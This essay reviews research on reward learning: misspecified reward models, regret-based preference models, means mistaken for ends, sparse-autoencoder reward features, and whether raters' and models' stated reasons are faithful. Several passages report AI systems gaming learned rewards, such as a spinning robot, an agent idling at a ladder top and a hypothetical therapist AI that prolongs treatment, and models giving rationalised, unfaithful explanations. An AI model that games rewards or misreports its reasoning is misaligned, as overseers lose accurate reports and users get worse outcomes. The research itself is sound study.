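The reaching robot folded its arm and spun far faster than anything in the training clips. In those clips, high speed was slightly correlated with high reward, so the reward model gave some credit for speed. It scored this behaviour 45, against 3.4 for the robot that reached the target properly. The spinning robot had therefore succeeded at maximising the learned reward, and the mistake lay in the reward model.

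Speed was a *distractor*, a feature that didn't affect the true reward. When Tien and colleagues removed the distractors from the reward model's inputs, the reaching robot did much better. Removing distractors didn't help with feeding, where the reward model's error involved a feature that did matter. The true reward depended on the distance between spoon and mouth. Nearly all the clips showed the spoon approaching from the front, so the reward model learned to reward movement in that direction, even when the spoon went past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

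They also hid the food from the reward model. The robot trained on this model brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way. It succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the reward model could see the food. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food. As with the driver and the school sign, the reward model gave extra weight to the features it could see.

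Tien and colleagues' reward models passed the test of fit but failed the tests of transfer and attribution. The robots were simple, and the reward models were small networks trained once on fixed data. Later work has looked for ways to choose better comparisons. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) describes a game in which the agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops, and an agent that takes a direct route stops only at the goal. A reward model may therefore learn to reward still water, which the agent can get by standing still anywhere. The paper's method selects the comparisons expected to reduce the model's uncertainty most. It had the highest average score in most of the paper's tasks, but the evidence was fairly weak because there were only five runs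 per task.

### Correcting one feature at a time

One way to counter a reward model's excessive preference for long answers is to subtract points for length. Lamparth and colleagues tried this while training a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, against a published reward model. With the largest penalty they tried, the average response fell from 204 to 170 tokens (words or pieces of words). But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. The same training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty was responsible. The model may have hedged less because hedging makes answers longer.

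They call this *reward bias substitution*. Features such as length, confidence and flattery are correlated with each other and with quality. When a developer stops one of them from raising the reward model's score, training pushes the language model towards others that still raise it.

Developers usually check whether a correction removed a bias by using a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from such a set can always distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every response in it. The new bias appears in the different responses that the language model produces after training. They show that an evaluator can tell the cases apart by also measuring those responses, including features that the correction didn't target. None of the 30 published studies of such corrections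 that they examined reported enough to certify success. Even a study that reported enough could rule out a shift in bias only among the features it measured.

A reward model can also exaggerate its raters' tastes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared people and reward models on pairs of responses that researchers had altered to be longer, more structured, vaguer or fuller of jargon. The reward models favoured jargon and vagueness much more than people did. The gap was smallest for structure, where it still averaged about 15%. Anyone who used these models to infer what the raters cared about would greatly overestimate how much the raters liked jargon.

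### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

A reward model can also go wrong because raters don't judge the way it assumes. This matters most when raters compare short clips of behaviour. The usual method scores each clip by its *partial return*, the sum of the rewards collected during the clip, and puts the scores into the Bradley-Terry formula.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an apparent counterexample to the assumption that people prefer the clip with the higher partial return. One clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. Another shows a car escaping a likely crash with only a scrape. The scrape is the only penalty in either clip, so the clip of the car about to crash has the higher partial return. Most people would presumably prefer the clip of the car that escapes.

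Knox and colleagues propose that people judge clips by *regret*, meaning how far the decisions in them fell short of the best available. If actions have predictable results, a clip that starts in state $s_0$ and ends in state $s_T$ has a regret of

$$V^*(s_0) - \Big[\sum_{t} r_t + V^*(s_T)\Big],$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the most reward an agent could still collect from state $s$. It is the best total possible at the start, minus what the agent collected and the best it can still get.

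Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal five steps away. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will pick each clip half the time. The first clip has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the second has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model therefore predicts that people will pick the first clip 98% of the time.

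The two accounts also treat luck differently. If someone buys a lottery ticket and wins, the partial return is high, even though buying the ticket was a poor decision. When results are partly random, the full version of regret compares the expected return of each action with that of the best available action, so winning does not reduce the regret for buying the ticket.

Knox and colleagues hired people online to compare clips of a vehicle making deliveries on a grid with coins, roadblocks and sheep. Regret predicted their choices better than partial return did, and reward functions learned using regret tended to produce better driving.

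The choice of model also affects what the comparisons can identify. If the robot's reward changed from −1 to +1 per step, it would do best by never reaching the goal. But when the clips in each pair are equally long, this change leaves every difference in partial return the same, so comparisons generated from partial return could never distinguish the two rewards. Regret would change, because heading for the goal would now be a mistake. Knox and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons of every possible pair of clips, the regret model recovers a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. The partial return model can fail to do so in several common settings.

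The guarantee assumes that raters can recognise a good decision, which Knox and colleagues expect to be less true where raters lack expertise. A beginner watching a chess clip may mistake a good sacrifice for a blunder, and the algorithm would then learn a reward for keeping pieces.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what an algorithm learns if it assumes people judge by partial return when they actually judge by regret. The algorithm learns each action's *advantage* instead of the reward. Advantage is 0 for the best action in a state and negative for any other. It equals the true reward after potential shaping, with each state's value as its potential. Like the logarithm solution in IRL, it specifies which actions to take but not the goal they serve. In the robot example, the final step onto the goal scores 0, as does every correct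 step before it, so a rater who wanted the robot to reach the goal would appear to want only a series of correct moves.

### Means that look like ends

People choose things partly for what they expect to follow, but common methods of reward learning treat those expectations as immediate reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) introduces this problem with an example. Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream while her AI assistant watches. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them only for her health. The assistant should cook them more often in the first case and look for a healthier ice cream in the second.

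They prove a simple version of this. Suppose people compare pairs of single steps from the same state to different ones, and choose according to how promising the new states are. An algorithm that assumes people are judging only the reward in those states will instead learn each state's *value*, which includes all the reward expected later. With enough comparisons linking all the states, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant.

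Marklund and colleagues show that this can be disastrous, even though an agent with such a reward is encouraged for each step in the right direction. Their example has three states, which can be thought of as a traveller's days at work, at an airport or on holiday. A day at work is worth 0, a day at the airport −1, and a day on holiday 100. The traveller can fly on holiday the day after reaching the airport but must then go back to work, and on average reaches the airport again after 100 working days. Going on holiday whenever possible averages nearly 1 point a day.

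Suppose the learned reward is right except that it gives a day at the airport 5 points, because a day there usually comes before a holiday. An agent that stays at the airport collects 5 points every day. An agent that goes on holidays would average only about 1 point a day, because it also has to spend so much time at work. The best policy under the learned reward is therefore to live at the airport, which is the worst possible policy under the true reward.

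Potential shaping later subtracts the credit it gives, but nothing subtracts these points, so the agent gains by waiting at the airport. The danger is greatest when the end is valuable but hard to reach often, and the means is easy to repeat but unpleasant or worthless in itself.

Marklund and colleagues think this explains a result that Borja Ibarz and colleagues reported in 2018. Ibarz's team had trained an agent on a learned reward for the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. The agent climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Professional therapists start by asking patients to resist a compulsion for about a minute, then for longer. An AI that had learned to value the short exercise for its own sake might repeat it forever, since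 a cured patient would stop coming.

*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes a model of choice that could help. It scores a clip by the reward collected in it plus the value of the state where it ends, and learns both from people's choices. The algorithm can then represent Alice's dislike of vegetables separately from her hopes for her health. But it still has to work out correctly how much reward and value each contribute to her choices, and in the airport example even a small error can keep the traveller there.

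Raters who judge written responses can also reward a means to what they want. Someone who can't check a medical answer may pick the one with more references, because references usually go with accuracy. A reward model that scores responses higher for having references predicts that choice well. A language model trained to maximize that score may learn to add references that have nothing to do with the question.

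### Naming the features

An ordinary reward model gives a score without any breakdown. Several recent methods provide one using a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that re-describes another model's internal activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, made the score a weighted sum of such features:

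$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i z_i ,$$

where $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ in response $y$ and $w_i$ is its weight. They then had another language model describe each feature by looking at texts that activate it. One feature with a positive weight responds to calculations and programming, and another to ethical considerations such as privacy. When Zhang and colleagues changed the weights of some safety features, scores shifted on the kind of response they were targeting and hardly moved elsewhere.

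This is good evidence about the reward model. Because the score is a sum, anyone can see which features raised it and by how much. The feature descriptions are less certain, since a short label based on a handful of texts may miss part of what activates a feature.

But a breakdown doesn't resolve the ambiguity in the training data. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds a reward model from the features whose frequency differs most between chosen and rejected responses. In the example with long correct answers, 73% of the chosen responses and 27% of the rejected ones would be correct, and the same percentages would be long. The method would therefore have no basis for selecting one feature over the other.

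Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, apply sparse autoencoders directly to preference data. They first look for how the two responses in a pair tend to differ, and call these differences the dataset's *measurable preferences*. Raters' views on refusals can't be measured, for example, if both responses always refuse a dangerous request. The features that predict raters' choices, after controlling for response length, are the dataset's *expressed preferences*.

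With about four active features per pair, the method improved on guessing by two thirds as much as a full reward model did, on average. It also showed how much datasets differ. On LMArena, a website where users vote between chatbots, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, while headings, lists and bold type raised it by 19. Reddit users favoured jokes and informal language, which raters in two other datasets disliked. A reward model trained on a mixture of these datasets would average over people who disagree, so its weight on jokes might be close to zero even if jokes mattered to nearly everyone. Movva and colleagues partly address this by learning separate weights for individual raters.

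These findings are useful to developers whatever the raters' reasons were. Movva and colleagues greatly improved a reward model's score on a safety test by relabelling LMArena examples in which users had voted against refusals. They say they can't be sure that the features they found influence people's choices, but note that a language model can learn a feature from the data even if that feature doesn't influence those choices.

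A large weight on length in an interpretable reward model shows that length raises the score, but raters could have produced that weight in several ways. They may enjoy thorough answers. They may have been unable to check the facts and taken length as a sign of care, in which case length influenced them but they wanted accuracy. Or they may have checked the facts and ignored length, and the accurate answers happened to be longer.

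Asking raters why they chose a response is one way to learn their reasons, although people can sincerely give reasons that played no part in their choice. The Community Alignment dataset includes raters' written explanations, which the feature-finding method had not used. A language model judged that 60% of these explanations matched at least one of the features active in the pair, compared with 33% for features picked at random from the inactive ones. This suggests that the features capture some of what raters say they care about. In the same dataset, emphasising sustainable and eco-friendly options lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 points. Some raters may dislike environmental advice, but others may have wanted a cheaper holiday or just an answer to their question.

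## Stated reasons: whether annotators and reward models give the real ones

If a rater's choice doesn't show why she made it, developers can ask her, and some do. The annotators for HelpSteer3, a dataset of comparisons between AI responses, wrote comments explaining their preferences. Some reward models can also produce reasons. A *generative reward model* is a language model that generates a critique of two responses before giving a verdict.

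Suppose a rater picks a long answer about tax because its confident tone won her over, and writes that she picked it because it was more accurate. A reward model trained on her explanation also writes that the answer is more accurate, but what actually tips its verdict is the answer's length. The two explanations agree perfectly, and both are false. There are three gaps to check:

- between a person's rationale (her written explanation) and her motive,
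- between a person's rationale and a model's rationale,
- between a model's rationale and the computation that produced its verdict.

The gap between two rationales is the easiest to measure because both are texts. But a close match between them doesn't show how large the other two gaps are.

### What raters write

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) describes an earlier dataset in which annotators justified their preferences in writing. A language model sorted the justifications by the factors they mentioned. Factors close to the dataset's own criteria, such as helpfulness and correctness, appeared in 90.1% of them. Style appeared in 5.9%, and sycophancy in 1.4%.

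The paper takes these figures as a sign that telling annotators to focus on substance worked. The guidance did get them to write about substance, but an annotator who knows she is supposed to ignore headings and a friendly tone is unlikely to write that they swayed her. Earlier research cited in the paper found that style and sycophancy substantially influence people's judgements. The guidance may have changed how the annotators chose, or only how they explained their choices. One could find out by checking whether differences in style predict choices in the same data, as Movva and colleagues did for other datasets.

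### Comparing a model's reasons with people's

Free-form comments are hard to compare with a model's critique. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, took 1,000 comparisons from HelpSteer3 and had GPT-5 break the annotators' comments into *atomic rationales*, which are short points that each make one specific criticism. In one comparison, a user had asked for ads for something called Tips, with the message that playing in advance relieves stress and a limit of 100. The annotators preferred response B, and their comments produced four points:

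- Response A leaves out the name "Tips".
- Response A uses hashtags, which don't suit an ad.
- Response A goes over 100 characters.
- Response B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

The model under test lists its own reasons in order of importance and then gives a verdict. A second language model compares the two lists and gives each pair of reasons a score $s_{ij}$, from 0 if model reason $j$ misses human reason $i$ to 1 if it makes the same point with the same evidence. Each reason can be used only once, so a broad remark such as "B follows the instructions better" can't match several human points. The total for a comparison is the highest that any one-to-one matching π can reach:

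$$S = \max_{\pi} \sum_{(i,j)\in\pi} s_{ij} .$$

*Rationale consistency* is the average share of the human reasons that the model recovers over $N$ comparisons:

$$RC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{S^{(k)}}{|R_h^{(k)}|},$$

where $|R_h^{(k)}|$ is the number of human reasons for comparison $k$.

The OpenAI models o3 and o3-mini both preferred response B, like the annotators. o3 identified the missing name, the excessive length and B's missing idea, so it scored 3/4. o3-mini scored 0; it praised B for its emojis and for a heading that described the ads as under 100 characters, but it didn't check the length.

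Across the whole benchmark, too, the two models agreed with the annotators' verdicts about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models that Wang and colleagues tested scored only around 0.4. Each comparison has an average of 4.4 points from annotators, so a score of 0.4 means that a model typically recovers fewer than two of them. It is hard to say how bad this is without knowing how closely one annotator's list would match another's.

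Wang and colleagues call the pattern "deceptive alignment", although in AI safety the term normally refers to a model that behaves well in training to hide different aims. While o3-mini reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons, nothing suggests that it was hiding anything.

Another team at Alibaba found the same problem a month earlier. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models reach the correct verdict with a flawed critique. The rate was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter reward model. When the models solved mathematics problems, they very rarely reached correct answers with invalid working. The difference arises because a comparison has only two possible verdicts, so a model that guesses will still be right half the time.

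"Flawed" here means that the critique differs too much from a human one. Zongqi Wang and colleagues checked this measure against 49 hand-labelled critiques, and the best version based only on core arguments matched 92% of the labels. But a model could still lose marks for finding a real fault that the annotators missed.

Rationale consistency is also a limited measure of people's reasons, because the step that breaks up the comments changes them. GPT-5 was instructed to keep specific criticisms and remove vague or subjective remarks. If a rater chose a poem because it moved her, that step could delete her real reason and keep a complaint about the other poem's rhymes. The step also merges comments from several annotators and drops points where they conflict, so the final list may not describe any one person's reasons.

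The list also doesn't show which points mattered most. o3 earned credit for noticing that B was missing an idea, but that flaw can't be a reason for preferring B, as both o3 and the annotators did.

### Training on reasons

Wang and colleagues then trained generative reward models to give reasons like the annotators'. The reward was a product:

$$R_{\text{final}} = R_{\text{rationale}} \times R_{\text{outcome}} .$$

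$R_{\text{outcome}}$ is 1 if the verdict matches the human label and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{rationale}}$ is higher when the model lists more of the human reasons and puts them near the top. A model with the right verdict but no matching reasons therefore receives no reward.

| | Before training | Trained on verdicts only | Trained on verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | 25% | 21% | 37% |
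| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 24% | 17% | 25% |
| Accuracy on RM-Bench | – | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| Accuracy on JudgeBench | – | 75.7% | 82.0% |

RM-Bench tests whether a judge can detect subtle differences without being misled by style, and JudgeBench tests difficult knowledge and reasoning. The accuracies are for the larger of the two trained models, but the smaller one also improved. A language model trained using the larger model scored 69% on creative writing, compared with 62% for one trained using the verdict-only version.

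Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. With the combined reward, that share fell below 0.1%.

The benchmark results are good evidence that learning from human rationales improves a reward model's judgments, but much weaker evidence that the rationales were the annotators' motives. If an ad breaks the length limit, that is a normative reason to prefer the other ad, whether or not it influenced anyone's choice. If an annotator chose ad B for its tone and noticed that ad A was too long only while writing her comment, a model that learned from the comment to count characters would still judge ads better.

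Training also improved consistency by only about 1 point on creative writing, where different annotators had written the reasons, compared with 12 points on HelpSteer3. The model may have learned, in part, what HelpSteer3's annotators tend to write about.

Because human critiques are expensive, Zongqi Wang and colleagues train another model to predict how well a critique would match a human one, and use its predictions for comparisons that no person has explained. The reward for those comparisons then depends on a guess about what a person would have written, which is one step further from people's reasons for choosing than a human critique is.

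### The stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) presents the classic evidence that people misreport why they chose something. In one study, interviewers asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had any effect.

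Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices using general ideas about what would plausibly cause them, not by observing what did. In another of their studies, which supports this more directly, students read a sad passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how strongly the passage affected them, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had read the version without it predicted much the same effect, so reading the description gave students no advantage over guessing when they judged its effect.

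Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They accept that some of the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that their studies don't show that people could never report accurately. They think people will often be right when the real cause is obvious and plausible, because their general ideas will then lead them to it.

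Philosophers have questioned whether the shoppers were wrong about their reasons. Sandis (2015), in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, argues that psychologists who study confabulation often confuse the reasons people act on with other things that motivate them. In his view, people may correctly report the considerations they acted on without knowing why they took those considerations to be reasons. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a related objection, that sceptics mistake the causes of a decision process for the process itself.

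Suppose a shopper chose the last pair because it seemed more finely knit. Its fine knit was her motivating reason even though she was wrong about it, just as the woman who paid her cousin was wrong about his rent. The pair's position may explain why it seemed finer, but she didn't count the position in its favour, so she gave the interviewer her real reason.

The objection is a good one, but the study doesn't show that this is what happened, because nobody recorded what she was thinking when she chose. She may equally have reached for the last pair without any view about the knit and thought of it only when the interviewer asked.

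A reward function fitted to these choices would have to depend on position, because the stockings didn't differ in anything else. It would predict other shoppers' choices quite well, but no shopper saw being on the right as a reason to prefer a stocking. So even if the stated reasons are invented, the fitted reward function wouldn't supply the real ones.

### Judges and sympathy

People trained professionally to give reasons can leave out something that influenced them. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) discusses an experiment by Spamann and Klöhn in which 31 US federal judges decided an appeal in a war crimes case. Some judges read about a defendant who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, while others read about one who ridiculed the court and showed no remorse. This difference was legally irrelevant. The experimenters also varied whether an earlier ruling favoured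 upholding or reversing the conviction.

When the earlier ruling favoured upholding the conviction, every judge did so for the unsympathetic defendant, but only 40% did so for the sympathetic one. Over the whole experiment, the earlier ruling had no statistically significant effect. Yet the judges mentioned precedent in 61% of their written explanations and sympathy in none.

Thirty-one judges is a small sample, and they had only an hour to decide. The experiment also compares groups, so it can't show which judges sympathy affected, or whether those judges knew it had. Some may have concealed its influence, since a judge isn't supposed to give sympathy as a ground. For others, sympathy may have made the legal argument for reversal look stronger. If one of these judges cited the law, she was honestly reporting what she acted on, and sympathy explains why the argument persuaded her.

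If developers trained a reward model to match the judges' rationales as well as their verdicts, it would score highest by favouring sympathetic defendants and citing precedent. It would learn the judges' bias and learn to leave it out of its explanations.

### Swapped faces

The stockings and appeal studies show a mismatch only across a group. Hall and Johansson wanted a method that could catch an individual giving a false reason. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) says that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness research, but that no experimental programme had continued its work. They intended their own method, *choice blindness*, to fill that gap.

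In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked them to choose the more attractive face. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph.

Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% counting those they reported afterwards. Making the two faces less alike didn't improve detection. Independent raters found no difference in detail, emotion or certainty between explanations of real choices and explanations of swapped ones.

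Some people clearly confabulated, giving reasons that could only have come from the swapped-in photograph of the woman they had turned down, such as her dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Others praised something that only their original choice had, such as a smile when the photograph in their hand showed a solemn face. Their first choice evidently still influenced what they said.

If invented and remembered reasons look alike, no one can tell from an explanation which kind it is, but it doesn't follow that most explanations are invented. Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that confabulation is the norm and that truthful reporting needs to be argued for, but the evidence doesn't establish this.

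### Swapped responses

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) used the same trick on people comparing AI responses. Fifty online workers each judged 20 pairs. After some choices, they saw the chosen response alone on a new page and were asked to justify choosing it. On four trials per person, the page instead showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none.

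Wu sorted the justifications by which response they described:

| Justification | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| Says that the response shown is the wrong one | 9% |
| Describes the response the person originally chose | 34.5% |
| Describes the response shown after the swap | 21% |
| Too vague to match either | 35.5% |

One participant had chosen an answer that connected Lucifer's title "morning star" with the planet Venus. After the swap, the page showed an answer that called Lucifer a planet and one of the brightest objects in the night sky. The participant praised it as specific and accurate, citing the claim about brightness.

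People clearly confabulated in 21% of the trials, so the headline figure of 91% should not be read as the rate of confabulation. In more than a third of the trials, people didn't report a swap but gave reasons that fitted their original choice, which suggests that they remembered something about why they had made it. Vague justifications, such as "Good response. I like it", could reflect either confabulation or memory. Language models did the initial sorting, and Wu acknowledges that having people check a sample would strengthen it.

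Wu concludes more broadly that the preferences used to train AI systems depend on how developers ask for them and may not reflect stable attitudes. The swap experiment is only indirect evidence for this, because participants chose before the swap, which therefore had no effect on their choices. Ordinary annotation records the choice without a swap. A participant may have chosen carefully, for good reasons, and then forgotten which of two unfamiliar texts she had picked. It is also fairly reasonable to trust a page that tells you what you selected. The experiment is therefore more direct evidence against the justifications than against the choices.

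To test whether the choices are stable, researchers would have to ask the same people about the same pairs again, which Wu suggests for future work. Wu reports that the participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. But this measures disagreement between people, and each person could still have a stable preference.

Other evidence suggests that preferences are *constructed*, meaning that people put them together when asked instead of looking up an answer they already have. Wu cites studies in which small changes to wording or display shifted annotators' choices. In others, the swap had lasting effects. People's later choices between faces followed the manipulated ones, and people whose answers to a political survey had been secretly reversed changed how they intended to vote. Asking people for reasons can therefore change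 the preference those reasons are supposed to explain, at least when they are shown the wrong choice.

A constructed preference can still have reasons behind it. Someone may have no preference between two explanations of the morning star until she reads them, notices that one mentions Venus, and chooses it for that reason. Her choice may still be a poor guide to what she would want next week, when she might notice something else.

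### What wrong labels would do

Wu also trained reward models on data with some labels deliberately reversed, so that the rejected response counted as the chosen one. With 10% reversed at random, the smaller of two reward models lost only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy. But the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses shrank much faster. Reversing 16% of the labels was enough to halve the gap in the smaller model, and reversing 33% was enough in the larger one.

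Random reversals should have this effect. If raters prefer A to B 95% of the time and 16% of the labels are reversed, A still wins about 81% of the comparisons. The best-fitting reward gap between A and B shrinks by about half, but A still has the higher reward, so the reward model's accuracy barely changes. Reversing the closest 30% of comparisons did much more damage than reversing the clearest 30%.

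Reversing half the labels removed all information about what raters preferred. Using the reward model to choose the best of up to 64 responses was then no better than choosing at random, although the model's scores for the chosen responses kept rising with the number of candidates. Its scores also rose with response length (rank correlation 0.39). A reward model can therefore favour long answers even when its labels contain no preference for them, and a developer would be wrong to treat this as evidence of what raters prefer.

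These results show how much harm wrong labels could do without anyone noticing, but not that real labels are this bad. The label is already recorded before the swap on the justification page, so failing to notice the swap doesn't change it.

### Whether a model's reasons produced its verdict

Developers might replace human raters with language models to avoid these problems. Wu ran a version of the swap on 15 models. After a model chose a response and explained its choice, Wu calmly told it that it had chosen the other response and asked it to elaborate. Nine models almost never accepted the false claim, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases.

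But a model can do this just by rereading the conversation, which the human participants couldn't. When the first answer contained only the choice and no explanation, DeepSeek-R1 went from accepting 1.5% of the false statements to accepting 52%. Three other models also became significantly worse, and six remained nearly perfect. In a further test, Wu correctly stated the model's choice but said the other response was much better. Of the 13 models for which this test was valid, the typical one abandoned its choice about 91% of the time. The models' ability to keep track of a choice is therefore little evidence that they will keep to it when challenged, and neither test shows whether their stated reasons produced the choice.

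Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it reflects what actually produced the answer. Training runs by Wang and colleagues give some evidence on whether a model's stated reasons are faithful. They trained one model only on verdicts and another on reasons as well. The verdict-only model learned to pick the right response about as well during training as the other, but its stated reasons got worse, so its verdicts evidently didn't depend on writing good reasons. When they rewarded only the reasons, the model began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning.

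A common test of faithfulness resembles the stockings study. Researchers add a hint to a question, see whether the model's answer changes to match it, and check whether the model mentions the hint in its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering. Studies from 2023 and 2025 found that models often rely on these hints without mentioning them.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Nor does repeating a hint show that the model used it, since the model may go on to reject the hint or solve the problem independently. The paper therefore counts a hint as acknowledged only if the model says that the hint influenced its answer. The language model used to judge this agreed with human annotators 80% of the time, so some apparent cases of unfaithfulness may be scoring errors.

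The dispute is similar to the one about the shoppers. A hint might lead a model to consider an answer, which it then gives because it finds a sound argument for it. Its stated reasoning would leave out one cause of the answer but correctly report another. If the model would have given the hinted answer whatever arguments it found, the stated reasoning is a rationalisation. Checking only whether the stated reasoning mentions the hint can't distinguish these cases.

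In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave five small language models two paraphrases of one summary, one labelled as the work of a language model and the other as the work of an older summarising program. They then reversed the labels without changing the texts. When the models gave a verdict directly and later saw the labels corrected, they changed their verdict in 76–85% of cases. The labels must therefore have mattered, although some of the models may have taken the correction itself as a request to reconsider. The results before the correction were less consistent, and false labels on their own hardly moved the direct verdicts towards the summary with the more favourable label.

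The models also rewrote their explanations heavily when the verdict stayed the same. This is weak evidence of rationalisation, because a language model may change its wording after any change to its instructions. New wording that fits the new label is stronger evidence. Two of the five models produced such wording fairly often, one in about 43% of explanations, and the other three did so in 10% or fewer.

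Making models reason before they decide can strengthen their preference for longer text. When Tapwal and colleagues asked models to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before choosing between summaries, padding one with redundant text raised its chance of winning by 9–14 percentage points, compared with 4–11 when the models simply gave a verdict. Going through the criteria seems to have given the models more ways to justify preferring the longer summary.

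A stricter procedure worked much better. The models first wrote notes on each summary, with supporting quotations, and couldn't change the notes afterwards. They then scored the summaries from the notes alone, and the scores determined the verdict. Padding now made a difference of at most 2 points, and correcting the labels changed only 5–22% of verdicts. The verdict is more likely to depend on the stated reasons under this procedure, because the reasons come first and the model must use them. However, the models could still see the labels while writing their notes, so a label could affect which evidence they quoted. The tests also covered only summaries and models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Tapwal and colleagues give no margins of error.

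Varying the facts of a case can also show whether a model's stated reasons fit its behaviour. When Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o the same appeal that the federal judges had decided, 99% of its explanations mentioned precedent, and its decisions generally followed precedent. None of its explanations mentioned sympathy, and the defendant's character made no significant difference to its decisions. On these two factors, GPT-4o's explanations matched its behaviour better than the judges' explanations matched theirs.

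This still doesn't prove that the explanations produced the decisions, since GPT-4o could have followed precedent by one process and written about it by another. The combined reward that Wang and colleagues used doesn't rule this out either, because a model that gives both good reasons and the right verdict gets the same reward even if it arrived at them separately.

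## Evidence that can tell one reason from another

The experiment on federal judges was informative because it changed the defendant's character and kept the law the same. The same approach can help identify any agent's reasons. If an agent has two possible reasons for a choice, an observer can look for or create a situation in which only one of them applies. Choice theorists and AI researchers have both tried to work out which situations to look for.

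### Choosing by properties

If you ask a teacher why she didn't become a banker, "because I preferred teaching" doesn't explain much. *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (Dietrich and List, 2016) uses this example to introduce a model of choice that includes reasons. In the model, a person sees each option as a bundle of properties but cares about only some of them, the *motivationally salient* ones.

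The model has two parts. A rule $M$ lists the properties the person cares about in each context $K$, and a ranking of bundles of properties stays the same in every context. If $P(x,K)$ is the set of all the properties that option $x$ has in context $K$, the person perceives $x$ as

$$x_K = P(x,K) \cap M(K)$$

and chooses the option whose bundle ranks highest.

Dietrich and List's main example extends Sen's story of the polite dinner guest. Four guests choose from a basket of fruit, and it is polite not to take the last fruit of its kind. Bonnie cares only about size. Pauline also likes big fruit but puts politeness first. Coco will take anything, unless the smell of chocolate-covered fruit makes him hungry, in which case he cares about size. William behaves like Pauline until he smells chocolate, and then like Bonnie.

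| Guest | Two small apples and a big banana | The same basket with a small chocolate-covered pear |
|---|---|---|
| Bonnie | Banana | Banana |
| Pauline | Apple | Apple |
| Coco | Any fruit | Banana |
| William | Apple | Banana |

William has the same ranking of bundles as Pauline. The chocolate changes only which properties he cares about.

The model can predict choices among new options, whereas a ranking of apples, bananas and pears implies nothing about mangoes. If Pauline finds two small mangoes and a big papaya, the model predicts that she will take a mango, because she is again choosing between an option that is small and polite and one that is big.

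That is a cautious prediction, because the new basket matches an old one on every property in the model. We can make a bolder prediction by ignoring properties the person doesn't care about. Bonnie doesn't care about politeness, so we can predict her choice from a basket where only the opportunities for politeness are new. For the boldest predictions, we also ignore differences between contexts that have never affected what the person cares about. These predictions can fail if a new context contains something that does, such as luxury goods nobody has offered her before. Dietrich and List argue that an explanation that fits old choices by coincidence is more likely to fail in new contexts, so successful predictions of this kind are some evidence that the explanation is right.

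The modeller has to supply the list of properties. If the list includes properties like "being this apple in this basket", the model can fit any choices, and its explanations explain no more than "I preferred it" does. Even with a sensible list, several explanations can fit the same choices. Coco may ignore size unless he smells chocolate, or he may always consider both size and chocolate but rank big fruit above small fruit only when there is chocolate in the basket. Dietrich and List prove that any explanation in which a person's concerns change with the context has an equivalent in which they stay the same.

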